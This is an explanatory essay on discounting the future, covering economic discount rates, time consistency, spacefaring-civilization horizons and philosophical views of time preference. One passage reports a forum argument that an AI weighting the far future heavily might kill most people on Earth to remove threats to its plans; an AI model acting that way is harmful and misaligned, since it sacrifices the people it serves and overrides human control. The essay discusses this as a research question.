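# Discounting the Far Future: Would Advanced AI and Civilizations Rationally Neglect Distant Consequences?

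## What does discounting the future mean?

Discounting the future means giving a consequence less weight because it comes later. Economists do this when they compare the cost of building a railway today with the hours it will save travellers in forty years, and most people do it when they choose a smaller payment now over a larger one next year. The effect is modest over a few years, but it compounds over centuries. An agent that discounts consequences by one per cent a year will value one life today above twenty thousand lives a thousand years from now.

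Would a rational agent reason like that, whether it is a person, a government, an advanced AI system or a civilization that might last for millions of years? The answer depends a good deal on why the agent discounts by one per cent. It may be indifferent to later people, or it may fear that there will be none.

### Functions, rates and factors

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a philosopher's survey of the economic literature, explains these weights through an exchange. A society can give up some amount of consumption today and receive one unit of consumption t years later. The most it should be willing to give up is the weight of a unit at delay t. The discount function D(t) lists these weights for every delay, with D(0) = 1. The discount rate ρ is the proportional fall in the weight per year:

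ρ = −D′(t) / D(t)

If the rate is the same at every delay, the result is exponential discounting:

D(t) = e^(−ρt)

The discount factor γ is the weight of the next period relative to this one. (Greaves uses "discount factor" for the whole of D.) For a period of length Δ it equals e^(−ρΔ), so a factor is hard to interpret without knowing the period. A factor of 0.99 per year leaves a weight of 0.37 after 100 years, while 0.99 per second leaves the same weight after 100 seconds.

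Hyperbolic discounting lets the rate fall with delay. Its usual form is

D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets the initial steepness. The rate at delay t is then k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and sinks towards zero.

| Discounting | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, ρ = 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Exponential, ρ = 1% | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| Exponential, ρ = 3% | 0.05 | 0.00000000000009 |
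| Hyperbolic, k = 1% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Small differences in the discount rate have large long-run effects. Greaves points out that a 2% rate gives a benefit a century away more than 54 times the weight that a 6% rate gives it. The shape of the discount function matters as much as its starting rate. The exponential discounter at 1% and the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1% treat next year almost identically, but at a thousand years their weights differ by a factor of about 2,000.

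### Five reasons to give a later benefit less weight

Suppose a town is considering a sea wall that would prevent a flood in a hundred years. The council might have any of five reasons to give that flood less weight than a flood tomorrow, and only one of them concerns time itself.

Pure time preference is the view that the suffering of the flood's victims matters less simply because it is a century away, with everything else about them held fixed. Greaves tests this view by asking whether the value of curing a headache depends on what year it is, given the same person in the same circumstances. There is a long-running dispute over whether anyone can defend answering yes.

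The townspeople of the next century may also be richer. A thousand pounds of damage hurts a rich family less than a poor one, so the council can discount future money while counting future welfare in full. If it expects the town to grow poorer, the same reasoning gives future money more weight. The argument doesn't apply to every good. The UK Treasury has long discounted health at 1.5% a year, well below its general rate, because it considers a healthy year worth no less to people who have more money.

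One reason to give less weight to a future flood is that the town may be empty by then. If a disaster that would empty the town has a constant hazard rate h, the chance that people still live there after t years is e^(−ht), which has exactly the form of exponential discounting. An agent who faces a 1% hazard and has no pure time preference can therefore make the same choices as an agent with 1% pure time preference and no hazard. But news that the hazard has halved would give only the first agent a reason to care more about the next century. The two kinds of discounting are easy to confuse. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used a 0.1% rate that comparison tables list as pure time preference, though Greaves notes that it was an allowance for human extinction.

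Uncertainty about the effect, because the wall might crumble or the town might move inland for other reasons, reduces the expected benefit but not the weight given to it. But someone who sees only the council's decisions can't tell a small benefit from a small weight. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review of the British government's rules for appraising public projects, make this point with the present-value formula, which divides expected net benefits by (1 + r)^t. Any adjustment to the denominator can be replaced by an adjustment to the numerator that gives the same result. They would adjust the numerator for the risk that a project becomes obsolete. When noisy forecasts make an agent act as though it cared less about later welfare, the behaviour is as-if discounting.

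Finally, the council could invest the money elsewhere. At a real return of 4% a year, a pound becomes about fifty pounds in a century, so if the wall prevents only twenty pounds of damage for each pound spent, the later townspeople would do better with the fund. This assumes that someone sets the money aside and that it reaches them. But Greaves observes that a project can be worse than another investment and still be better than spending the money now.

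### The Ramsey equation

Economists combine pure time preference and growing wealth in a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption (goods and money), δ is the rate of pure time preference (the discount rate on welfare itself), and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly the welfare gained from an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. It is defined as η = −c·u″(c)/u′(c), where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consumption c. If η = 1, a pound does twice as much good for someone with half the income. If η = 0, it does the same good for everyone and the growth term is zero.

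To derive the equation, suppose we give up a small amount x today in return for one extra unit at time t. Giving up x lowers welfare by x·u′(c₀), where c₀ is consumption today. The extra unit adds u′(c_t), which pure time preference multiplies by e^(−δt). The loss and the gain are equal when x = e^(−δt)·u′(c_t)/u′(c₀). If η is constant, u′(c) is proportional to c^(−η), and if consumption grows at rate g, the ratio of the two marginal utilities is e^(−ηgt). So x = e^(−(δ + ηg)t), and the discount rate on consumption is δ + ηg.

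For years, the British Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5%, as Freeman and Groom explain. This consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference (δ), 2% for growing wealth (ηg, with η = 1 and g = 2%) and 1% for catastrophic risk. Over thirty years, growing wealth alone reduces the weight of a pound to 0.55, catastrophic risk alone to 0.74 and pure time preference alone to 0.86. Together they reduce it to 0.35. Most of this reduction comes from the expectation that people will be better off, rather than from impatience.

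The recent change also did not require anyone to care more about later welfare. In November 2026, the government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). To derive the new rate, Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, lowered growth to 1.5% and raised η to 1.25. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. After checking this against bond yields and a survey, they settled on 2%, and a 1% premium for the riskiness of ordinary projects brought the total to 3%.

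### Why interest rates do not reveal pure time preference

The economist William Nordhaus argued, against Stern, that the discount rate should be based on market returns rather than ethics. Stern's inputs (δ = 0.1%, η = 1, g = 1.3%) gave a rate of only 1.4%, while Nordhaus put real returns on capital at around 6%. Matching even a 4% return would require raising either δ to 2.7% or η to 3, with Stern's other inputs unchanged.

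Nordhaus meant this as a charge of inconsistency. It also shows why the market can't settle the value of δ. One observed number can't determine two unknowns, so a 4% return is equally consistent with a pure time preference of 2.7%, 0.1% or zero. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves compares published rates, including one from a 2005 French government report that reached 4% with δ = 0, entirely from η = 2 and g = 2%.

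Economists must also choose which interest rate to use. Freeman and Groom put the real yield on medium-term British government bonds at slightly over 2% and the extra return on shares at about 5 percentage points. Many savers hold both, so the gap must come from something other than time preference, chiefly risk. Bond yields also move for reasons unrelated to patience. Freeman and Groom attribute the wide gap in recent years between bond yields and the Treasury's rate partly to central-bank bond purchases. If a real yield of −1% revealed pure time preference, then with η = 1 and growth of 1.5%, savers would value later welfare *more* than present welfare, by 2.5% a year, which few economists would conclude.

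Market returns match the Ramsey rate only if society already saves the right amount and private returns equal social returns. Greaves calls the second assumption "wildly implausible", because investors routinely ignore costs and benefits that fall on others. Even if we could infer people's attitudes perfectly from their savings, we would learn how they view their own later years, which may differ from how they view strangers born in 2300.

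Studies of how individuals choose between earlier and later rewards raise a similar difficulty. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of empirical research and found "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that different studies implied. They insist on separating time preference from the other influences on such choices.

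### Time consistency

A plan is time-consistent if an agent that prefers it now will still prefer it later, provided the agent learns nothing new. An exponential discounter's plans for choosing between future rewards are time-consistent because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, which doesn't change as the dates approach.

A hyperbolic discounter can abandon its own plan even when nothing has changed except the date. For example, suppose an agent with k = 0.1 per day must choose between 10 units of value on day 30 and 15 units on day 37. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5 and the larger one 15/(1 + 3.7) = 3.2, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, the smaller reward is worth its full 10 and the larger one 15/1.7 = 8.8, so the agent takes the 10. Its preference switches on day 26, when both rewards are worth 7.1. An exponential discounter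 facing the same offers would prefer the larger reward throughout if its discount rate were below about 5.8% a day, and the smaller one throughout if its rate were higher.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie cites scores of experiments that report the hyperbolic pattern in people. If the pattern is real, he argues, people have grounds for a basic mistrust of their future selves. An agent that foresees its own reversal has a reason on day 0 to restrict its later choices, while an exponential discounter in this example never does.

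A constant rate doesn't rule out regret, though. Greaves describes Ben, who discounts tomorrow steeply but values past and present pleasures equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. He sticks to the choice on Tuesday, but on Wednesday he wishes he had waited. Greaves thinks this is arguably less bad than making a plan that one knows one will try to undo.

A planner's discount rate can fall over time because of uncertainty about the right rate, rather than weakness of will. Suppose a planner thinks the right rate is either 1% or 5%, with even odds. The average of the weights these rates give to a benefit a century away is 0.19, equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7%. At a thousand years, the equivalent rate is under 1.1%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998. Christian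 Gollier later showed that averaging future values instead of present ones produces a rising rate. According to Greaves, the debate that followed largely upheld something like Weitzman's conclusion, though participants disagreed about why.

Governments that adopt falling discount rates face the consistency problem. Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for the first thirty years and 2.5% for years 31 to 75. Consider a project that would cost £1.00 in year 40 and return £1.30 in year 50. Evaluated today, it passes, because at 2.5% a year over that decade it needs to return only £1.28. If the same schedule is still in force in year 40, the decade will fall within its first thirty years, so officials will apply 3%, require £1.34 and cancel the project.

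### Neglect

In a given choice, an agent neglects the future beyond some date if it gives later consequences too little weight to change what it chooses. We can test for this by leaving out those consequences and checking whether the choice stays the same.

Whether an agent neglects the far future depends on the stakes as well as the discount rate. At 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away has to be about 22,000 times as large as a present one to balance it, which is a lot but not absurd if the choice affects a whole civilization. At 3% the figure is about eleven trillion, and at 0.1% it is less than three. If every year is equally good, forever, an agent that discounts at 1% values everything after the first thousand years at less than two days of the present, so those later years will affect very few of its decisions. At 0.1% the same stretch is worth 368 present years.

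An agent can also neglect the far future while caring about it. It may count later welfare in full and still ignore the year 3000 because it can't tell which of its options would make that year better.

Whether an agent should discount the future is a separate question from whether it will. Nordhaus's appeal to market returns treats the discount rate as something to observe. Greaves replies that in policy the question is how society ought to value later goods, and that people's habits alone don't settle it. Likewise, a proof that pure time preference is a mistake would not stop voters, or an AI system whose training rewarded quick results, from having it. Calling an agent "rational" doesn't show that it discounts as it should. If rationality means only that an agent's preferences are consistent over time, someone who discounts future welfare at a steady 3% may qualify while giving almost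 no weight to welfare in the year 3000.

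## Would a spacefaring civilization with a constant discount rate ignore its far future?

A civilization that spreads through space keeps gaining resources, so its far future may hold vastly more people than its present. PhilGoetz (2011), in the LessWrong forum post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, argued that this growth can't outweigh a constant discount rate. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilization can occupy a region with a radius of at most t light years. The area it occupies grows as t² if it spreads across a flat galactic disc, and the volume grows as t³ if it spreads in every direction. Exponential discounting multiplies the value of whatever happens at that date by e^(−ρt), which eventually shrinks faster than any power of t grows.

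A quantity that grows as tⁿ has a proportional growth rate of n/t per year. This can start far above the constant discount rate ρ, but it falls to ρ in year n/ρ. With n = 3 and a 1% discount rate, that is year 300. From then on, each year counts for less than the year before, even though the civilization keeps adding star systems.

### The calculation and its correction

PhilGoetz modelled the Milky Way as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, densest at the centre and thinning to nothing at 50,000 light years. His civilization starts at the centre, expands at the speed of light, uses every star perfectly on arrival and never exhausts one. He chose these assumptions to favour the future. After t years the civilization holds about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars, but he dropped the second term, which also favours the future. He assumed that investments double every ten years and took the discount rate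 from that return, so the weight on future value halves every ten years and the discount rate ρ is (ln 2)/10, or about 6.9% a year.

If value is proportional to the number of stars in use, the discounted total is

∫₀^∞ 120t² e^(−ρt) dt = 240/ρ³ ≈ 720,667

in units of one star used for one year. The first ten years supply 24,008 of this, or 3.3%.

PhilGoetz reported almost the reverse, a total of 6006 with 5805 in the first ten years and only 3.3% in the rest of time. But 5805 is the integral from year ten onwards. Both numbers also omit the factor of 120, which doesn't affect the shares. The commenter Dreaded_Anomaly posted the correct figures, and PhilGoetz replied that they failed a sanity check, because with a halving time of ten years, half the value should arrive in the first ten. That would be right if the number of stars were constant, but this civilization has a hundred times as many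 in year ten as in year one.

Done correctly, the integral puts half the value in the first 39 years and 99% in the first 121. So his conclusion survives, but the horizon is about a century rather than a decade. A civilization that expands in three dimensions has a slightly longer horizon, about 10/ρ years:

| Discount rate per year | 99% of value falls within, if value grows as t² | The same, if value grows as t³ |
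|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 121 years | 145 years |
| 1% | 840 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.1% | 8,400 years | 10,000 years |
| One in a million | 8.4 million years | 10 million years |

Stars cluster in galaxies, so t³ is only a rough guide. But the exact power hardly matters, because each extra dimension adds less than 2/ρ years. The discount rate matters much more, and a civilization with a low enough rate could plan for millions of years. The far future still becomes negligible eventually. With t³ growth, everything after year 100/ρ contributes about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ of the total. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is the year 100,000, about when a light signal sent today from one edge of the Milky Way would reach the other.

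PhilGoetz's conclusion that a discounting agent "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet" doesn't follow, though. A commenter objected that an agent with the same values would get more of what it wanted by expanding, and PhilGoetz replied that expanding means giving up something else. In his own model, however, expansion is worth 720,667 units, roughly 50,000 times as much as using a single star forever, which is worth 1/ρ, or about 14 units. An impatient civilization would therefore expand quickly, but it would neglect any consequence that arrives after its horizon. It would accept certain extinction in year 1,000 in exchange for a slightly cheaper fuel, because the years after that date hold about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the value.

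### Fast minds and paused minds

Suppose the members of the civilization are software and think Y times as fast as we do. If they discount by ρ for each year they *experience*, they discount by Yρ for each calendar year, and the t³ horizon shrinks to 10/(Yρ) calendar years. Faster thinking may produce more value per star, but it would do so at every date, so it wouldn't change each date's share of the total. Because a probe can't travel faster than light, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience more than 4,000 years while the probe flew to the nearest star. If it discounted at 1% per experienced year, it would give anything the probe found there a weight of less than 10⁻¹⁸.

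PhilGoetz considered a speed-up of 100, at which the first ten calendar years hold all but a fraction of 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the value. He thought a speed-up of 1,000 was a conservative forecast for human-level software.

Whether discounting follows subjective time depends on why the agent discounts. An agent that discounts because it dislikes waiting has a reason to count experienced years, but one that discounts for the risk of asteroid strikes doesn't, since thinking faster doesn't raise that risk per calendar year.

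If discounting follows subjective time, the agent can also suspend its own experience while it waits. Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments that it could put itself into digital or cryonic storage, let automated probes colonize the galaxy, and wake up to enjoy the result, which it would discount very little. Its horizon in calendar years could then be as long as it likes, provided it trusts the probes and the storage. Shulman himself had no wish to do this. He said he didn't care whether distant galaxies filled with happy people in five years or a billion, and that his concern for such people was bounded. He thought a discount rate represented this bounded concern badly.

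### Could growth stay exponential?

The argument fails if value can grow exponentially forever at a rate above ρ. PhilGoetz considered two ways this might happen: the civilization might keep finding more resources at an exponential rate, or keep getting more value out of each star.

The speed of light limits growth in resources. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) describes two thresholds. At the "Dyson Limit", energy demand equals the Sun's entire output. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶, so growth of 2% a year would reach this limit in roughly 1,500 years. At the "Asimov Limit", further exponential growth would require expansion at light speed. If a civilization fills a sphere of radius R and grows by a fraction r each year, its border has to move outward at rR/3, because a sphere's volume grows proportionally three times as fast as its radius.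 At 2% a year, the border reaches light speed at a radius of 150 light years, after which the growth rate can only fall.

A temporary boom still matters a great deal. Suppose a civilization discounts at 1% a year and grows at 2% a year for 1,500 years. If value is proportional to energy use, each year of the boom counts for 1% more than the last, and the final year counts for about three million times as much as the first. PhilGoetz dismissed this possibility, arguing that the civilization would be in a worse position once growth hit its limit than when it started. He is right about the years after the limit, when discounting outweighs growth. But the boom postpones the horizon by as long as it lasts, which at low discount rates could make the next millennium or two far more important than the present.

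Getting ever more out of each star is no more promising. Suppose value depends on information processing. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* reports an upper bound of about 10¹²⁰ on the number of bits that all the matter in the universe has processed so far. A civilization that went from processing one bit to processing 10¹²⁰ would offset only about 27,600 years of discounting at 1%, because the natural logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is about 276. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that the total information a civilization can ever process is also limited, because the accelerating expansion of the universe gives it access to only a finite volume, even after infinite time. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) more tentatively raises the possibility that no directly measurable quantity in our universe can grow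 without limit.

We might be wrong about the physics, and that possibility could make the far future dominate an agent's decisions despite a constant discount rate. Shulman mentions the possibility that a civilization could create new universes and expand into them exponentially. If value grew faster than ρ forever, the discounted total would be infinite. For an agent that maximizes expected value, any nonzero probability of this outcome would outweigh everything else, however impatient the agent is. Shulman credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the general point that uncertainty about growth can bring back the large sacrifices for the future that people propose discounting to avoid.

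### A discount rate borrowed from investors

The weakest step in the argument is the 6.9% discount rate. PhilGoetz defended it as the rate "computed by the collective intelligence of all the investors on Earth". But he needed a discount rate on welfare, and investors' returns don't reveal pure time preference.

Steve Rayhawk, another commenter, imagined two kinds of agent that make identical near-term investments. The first cares less about later goods and discounts them at exactly the market rate. The second cares only about something it will buy in the distant future, and wants money early so that it has longer to grow. But the second agent discounts only for as long as its investments earn returns.

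Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments that physics rules out exponential returns forever, which is the premise of PhilGoetz's post. If resources grow as t³, the return on expansion is 3/t a year, or 0.3% in year 1,000. An agent that discounts at this falling rate gives each unit of resources a weight proportional to 1/t³. This cancels the growth, so every later year has the same total value and there is no horizon beyond which the agent ignores the future.

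The horizon returns only if we assume a constant pure time preference. At the British Treasury's 0.5%, the t³ horizon is 2,000 years. PhilGoetz held that only a constant rate is consistent, but even if he is right, consistency doesn't determine whether the rate should be 6.9%, 0.5% or zero.

### A civilization that does not discount

PhilGoetz was also uneasy about AIs that give the far future a lot of weight. He wrote that an AI that ignored the far future might never leave Earth, but it also wouldn't kill most of the people on Earth to remove a threat to its plans during a dangerous transition. If every later year counts as much as the present one, the distant future can outweigh any concern for the present.

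Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives might be lost, without discounting, if space colonization is delayed. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars, that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. Computers across the supercluster could then simulate 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay in colonizing the supercluster means losing about 10²⁹ potential lives. With only biological humans, ten billion per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

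This looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion for utilitarians who want to maximize total welfare. Delay loses a little of the future, while an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently cripples its potential, loses nearly all of it. If colonization would yield a billion good years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth ten million of them. Any delay we could realistically cause is a matter of years or decades, so safety should come first. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes, though Bostrom's title refers to the cost of delay.)

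Bostrom remarked that even with some discounting of future goods, the loss from delay would be enormous. But whether safety takes priority over speed depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. Suppose survival is already likely, so that raising its probability by one percentage point adds about 1% to the expected value of colonization. A delay of d years multiplies that value by e^(−ρd), so the increase in safety is worth a delay of about 0.01/ρ years. That is 10,000 years at a discount rate of one in a million, ten years at 0.1% and one year at 1%. Safety easily takes priority at the lowest rate, but at 1%, a project that brings colonization forward by two years is worth more than one that cuts the risk by a percentage point.

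A civilization can also have reason to hurry without discounting at all. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares about people who exist now or will exist anyway, but sees no loss if other possible people are never created. If advanced technology could keep present people alive long enough to enjoy the colonized supercluster, every year of delay means that some of them die first. She therefore has to balance speed against safety, however low her discount rate.

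### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization with a zero discount rate and finite resources still has to decide when to use them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that it might do almost nothing for a trillion years. They start from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. Each joule can therefore support more computation in colder surroundings.

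The universe's background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin. It cools exponentially as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a floor near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. By then a joule would support about 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today, a far larger gain than a civilization could get by travelling. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that expansion at 99% of light speed would bring in about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster. They propose that early civilizations have gathered what they need and are now aestivating (sleeping through a hot season), which would explain why we see no sign of them.

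Under this plan, a gain of 10³⁰ offsets a wait of 1.4 trillion years only if the discount rate is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. A civilization with a rate of one in a million a year, which looked patient in the table above, would reject it. But Sandberg and colleagues, like Shulman, answer that if the civilization discounts by experienced time and can pause itself, the wait would count as only an instant. They think it would still need good internal coordination, because its members may differ in their patience, and machines to guard its territory while it was paused.

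In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the physics. They argue that a computer uses up negentropy when it erases errors. Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have at the same energy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. The case for waiting assumes that the computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it. A civilization could run an engine between a hot body and a cold one and use the work to clear its memory, moving the entropy into the colder body. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on the background temperature.

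Waiting pays only after those differences are gone. Suppose everything the civilization owns has settled at 300 kelvin while the background falls from 3 kelvin to 0.3. The number of bits it can erase by letting heat flow from a store at temperature T_R to a background at temperature T is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

If the civilization starts at once, it gets about 94 units and cools its store to 3 kelvin. It gains almost nothing more by continuing to use each small temperature difference as the background cools. If it waits until the background cools to 0.3 kelvin, it gets about 992 units. But it needn't wait while there is unclaimed matter within reach. It could build an insulated container, trap some of the radiation inside and put entropy there, without giving up the later bonus. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a falling background temperature gives a civilization an extra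 reason to control as much of the universe as possible, including the cold and inert parts. They also caution that their model leaves out much of the real cosmology, and that a more realistic one might undo both arguments.

So a patient civilization would probably expand early, as an impatient one would, and an observer couldn't tell them apart by how far they had spread. They would differ in how fast they computed. Bennett and colleagues note that a computing step wastes less negentropy the more slowly it happens, until the errors that build up in the meantime waste more than the slowness saves. A civilization with a zero discount rate and a limited stock of negentropy would compute at close to the speed that wastes the least. One that discounted at 1% would compute faster and use up its stars sooner, because it would give almost no weight to the computation it lost thousands of years later.

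## Is it irrational to care less about later welfare?

An impatient civilization that uses up its stars early may understand the physics perfectly. Any mistake would then be in its pure time preference, and philosophers disagree about whether such a preference can be mistaken. The easiest case to start with is one person choosing among her own pleasures and pains, because nobody else suffers if she chooses badly.

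### One person and her own future

Suppose Alice can have one hour of pleasure this year or two hours of equally intense pleasure in twenty years. She is certain she will live to enjoy either. She takes the single hour only because it comes sooner.

On the Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, Alice hasn't reasoned badly. She can use reason to correct false beliefs and work out how to get what she wants, but reason doesn't determine what she ultimately wants. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes the version that modern economists adopted. They take preferences as given and criticize only sets of preferences that conflict, so they wouldn't criticize Alice just for having a high discount rate. Hume himself was less tolerant of time preference, which he traced to a deficiency in how people think about the future, as Ahmed (2018) notes in *Rationality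 and Future Discounting*.

The opposing view has a long history. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls held that something's being earlier or later is not in itself a rational ground for caring more or less about it. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, applies the same idea to pain, arguing that we shouldn't postpone a pain if we know that doing so will make it much worse. An hour of pleasure feels the same to Alice whichever year it falls in, so she seems to have given up an hour for nothing. On the neutral view, as Greene describes it in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, her preference is arbitrary and leaves her with less pleasure by her own standards.

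A Humean would dispute the words "by her own lights". Alice wants the largest total of pleasure after giving nearer hours more weight, and by that standard she chose correctly. To show that she is irrational, Sidgwick and Rawls also need the premise that distance in time can't matter in itself. That premise is hard to prove to someone who denies it, but most of us accept something similar about other positions in time. If Alice cared less about headaches on odd-numbered days, we would think something was wrong with her preferences, even if she never contradicted herself.

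In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects the bias towards the near should be completely neutral about time. People usually want their pleasures soon, but they also want their pains to be over. Many would rather have had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a short one tomorrow. Philosophers tend to condemn the bias towards the near and excuse the bias towards the future, a combination Greene and Sullivan consider untenable. If position in time is no reason to care less about next year, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to care less about last year. But someone who is confident that it is reasonable to feel relieved after an operation has some reason to doubt that position in time never matters.

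### Strotz's result

A Humean who won't criticize Alice's discount rate can still criticize her if she changes her mind about the same two rewards merely because time has passed. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed how much avoiding such changes of mind restricts an agent whose weights depend only on delay.

Suppose one reward is a years away and another comes b years after it. Today the second has a weight of D(a + b)/D(a) relative to the first. When the first reward arrives, the delays have shrunk to 0 and b, so the relative weight is D(b)/D(0), which is just D(b). If the agent is to trade one reward against the other on the same terms both times, then for every a and b

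D(a + b) = D(a) · D(b)

The only continuous, positive functions with this property are the exponentials, D(t) = e^(−ρt). An agent that discounts by any other function of delay will reverse its preference on some choices.

Ahmed shows how a reversal can leave someone worse off. Alice expects 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she counts a Thursday unit as worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but by Tuesday, with Wednesday so close, she counts it as worth only 0.2. On Monday someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units. She accepts, because the 30 units are worth 24 Wednesday units to her (30 × 0.8), more than the 20 she gives up. On Tuesday she is offered 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units. She accepts again, because the 40 units are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her (40 × 0.2), less than the 10 she gains. She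 ends up with 50 units on each day, 10 fewer than she originally expected.

Foreseeing Tuesday's offer doesn't help her. If she refuses the first trade, she will still accept the second and end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. On Monday she values that outcome at 86 and 50 units on each day at 90, so she knowingly accepts both trades. To avoid this, she would need a way to commit on Monday to refusing Tuesday's offer.

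Strotz's result doesn't require a positive discount rate. An agent is also consistent if ρ is zero or negative, which gives later welfare equal or greater weight, or if it discounts at 60% a day. Callender remarks that the exponential discounter's only sure virtue is that it sticks to its plans, even though they may lead to ruin.

The result also assumes that weights depend only on delay. Callender uses the economist Yoram Halevy's distinction between stationarity, invariance and time consistency. An agent's preferences are *stationary* if, at any one moment, postponing two rewards by the same amount never changes which it prefers. They are *invariant* if the way it compares rewards at two given delays doesn't depend on today's date. Any two of the three conditions imply the third, so an agent can give up stationarity and remain time consistent, provided it also gives up invariance.

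Ahmed gives an example of an agent that weights day x in proportion to 1/(1 + x), where x counts days from a fixed starting date rather than from today. On day 0, moving a reward from day 1 to day 2 cuts its value by a third, while moving one from day 8 to day 9 cuts it by only a tenth. This resembles hyperbolic discounting, except that the agent's preferences don't reverse as time passes, because on day 7 the delay from day 8 to day 9 still reduces the reward's value by a tenth. The agent also becomes more patient as it ages. If x counts years instead of days, its annual discount rate is about 1% after a century and 0.1% after a millennium.

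Ahmed finds this hard to justify, since it is unclear why the time Alice has already lived should affect how much she cares about next week. An agent that could rewrite its own preferences might still adopt such weights to stop its later selves from overruling it. Some date-tied weights are much less benign. An agent that cares equally about every day up to the end of 2999, and not at all about any day after that, is also time-consistent.

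To close this gap, Callender constructs what he considers the best argument for exponential discounting. It adds Rawls's premise that position in time is no reason to care more or less, which rules out weights tied to dates. Callender rejects the argument and thinks non-exponential discounting is often rational. Rawls's premise also rules out every discount rate except zero, because distance from the present is as much a position in time as a calendar date is. Anyone who uses the premise to defend a steady 3% rate has to explain why it applies to dates but not to delays.

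The distinction between the three conditions also weakens the evidence that people are inconsistent. In a typical experiment, people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. They express both preferences on the same day, so nobody has changed their mind. To find a reversal, researchers have to ask the same people again later. Callender reports that when a team did this in rural Nigeria, 43% of subjects were inconsistent over time, but only about half of those had also violated stationarity. Invariance was the condition violated most often. Some of the inconsistent subjects had a good reason to change their minds, because their incomes had fallen unexpectedly.

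### Growing apart from oneself

Parfit thought that weaker psychological connectedness, rather than time itself, is a good reason to care less about one's distant future. Connectedness consists of the memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits that carry over from one time to another, and it is part of what gives Alice a special concern for her future self. Because it weakens over the years, she may care less about herself at eighty, much as she cares less about a stranger than about a close friend.

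Ahmed mainly targets this argument. Suppose half of Alice's concern for her future self rests on memories, half of which fade each day, and half on character traits, a fifth of which change each day. These rates are unrealistically fast, but they keep the arithmetic short. She then weights her welfare one, two and three days ahead at 0.65, 0.445 and 0.319. The weight falls by 32% from the first day to the second, but by only 28% from the second to the third. Memories fade faster than traits, so traits make up a growing share of the remaining connections, and her discount rate falls with delay. If she takes the same attitude every day, she can be exploited again, though for smaller stakes. On Monday she would give up 20 Wednesday units for 28 on Thursday, and on Tuesday she would give up 29 Thursday units to get the 20 back. She can avoid this only if all her connections fade at the same rate.

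Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument supports only a kind of discounting that is arguably irrational. Oddly, someone who discounts for Parfit's reason can be exploited, while someone who discounts at a steady rate for no reason cannot. This might count in favour of steady discounting, or it might suggest that immunity to exploitation isn't a very demanding standard of rationality.

### When the later welfare belongs to someone else

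Alice harms herself if she neglects her old age, but a generation that neglects the year 3000 harms other people. It then no longer helps much to show that the generation's preferences are consistent, because they could still be unjust.

Frank Ramsey, whose equation economists use to set discount rates, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, suspect he was repeating the orthodoxy of his day. Elsewhere, Ramsey compared his picture of the world to a drawing in perspective, with people in the foreground and tiny stars. He added that everything will eventually die, but the "present value at compound discount" of that outcome is almost nothing.

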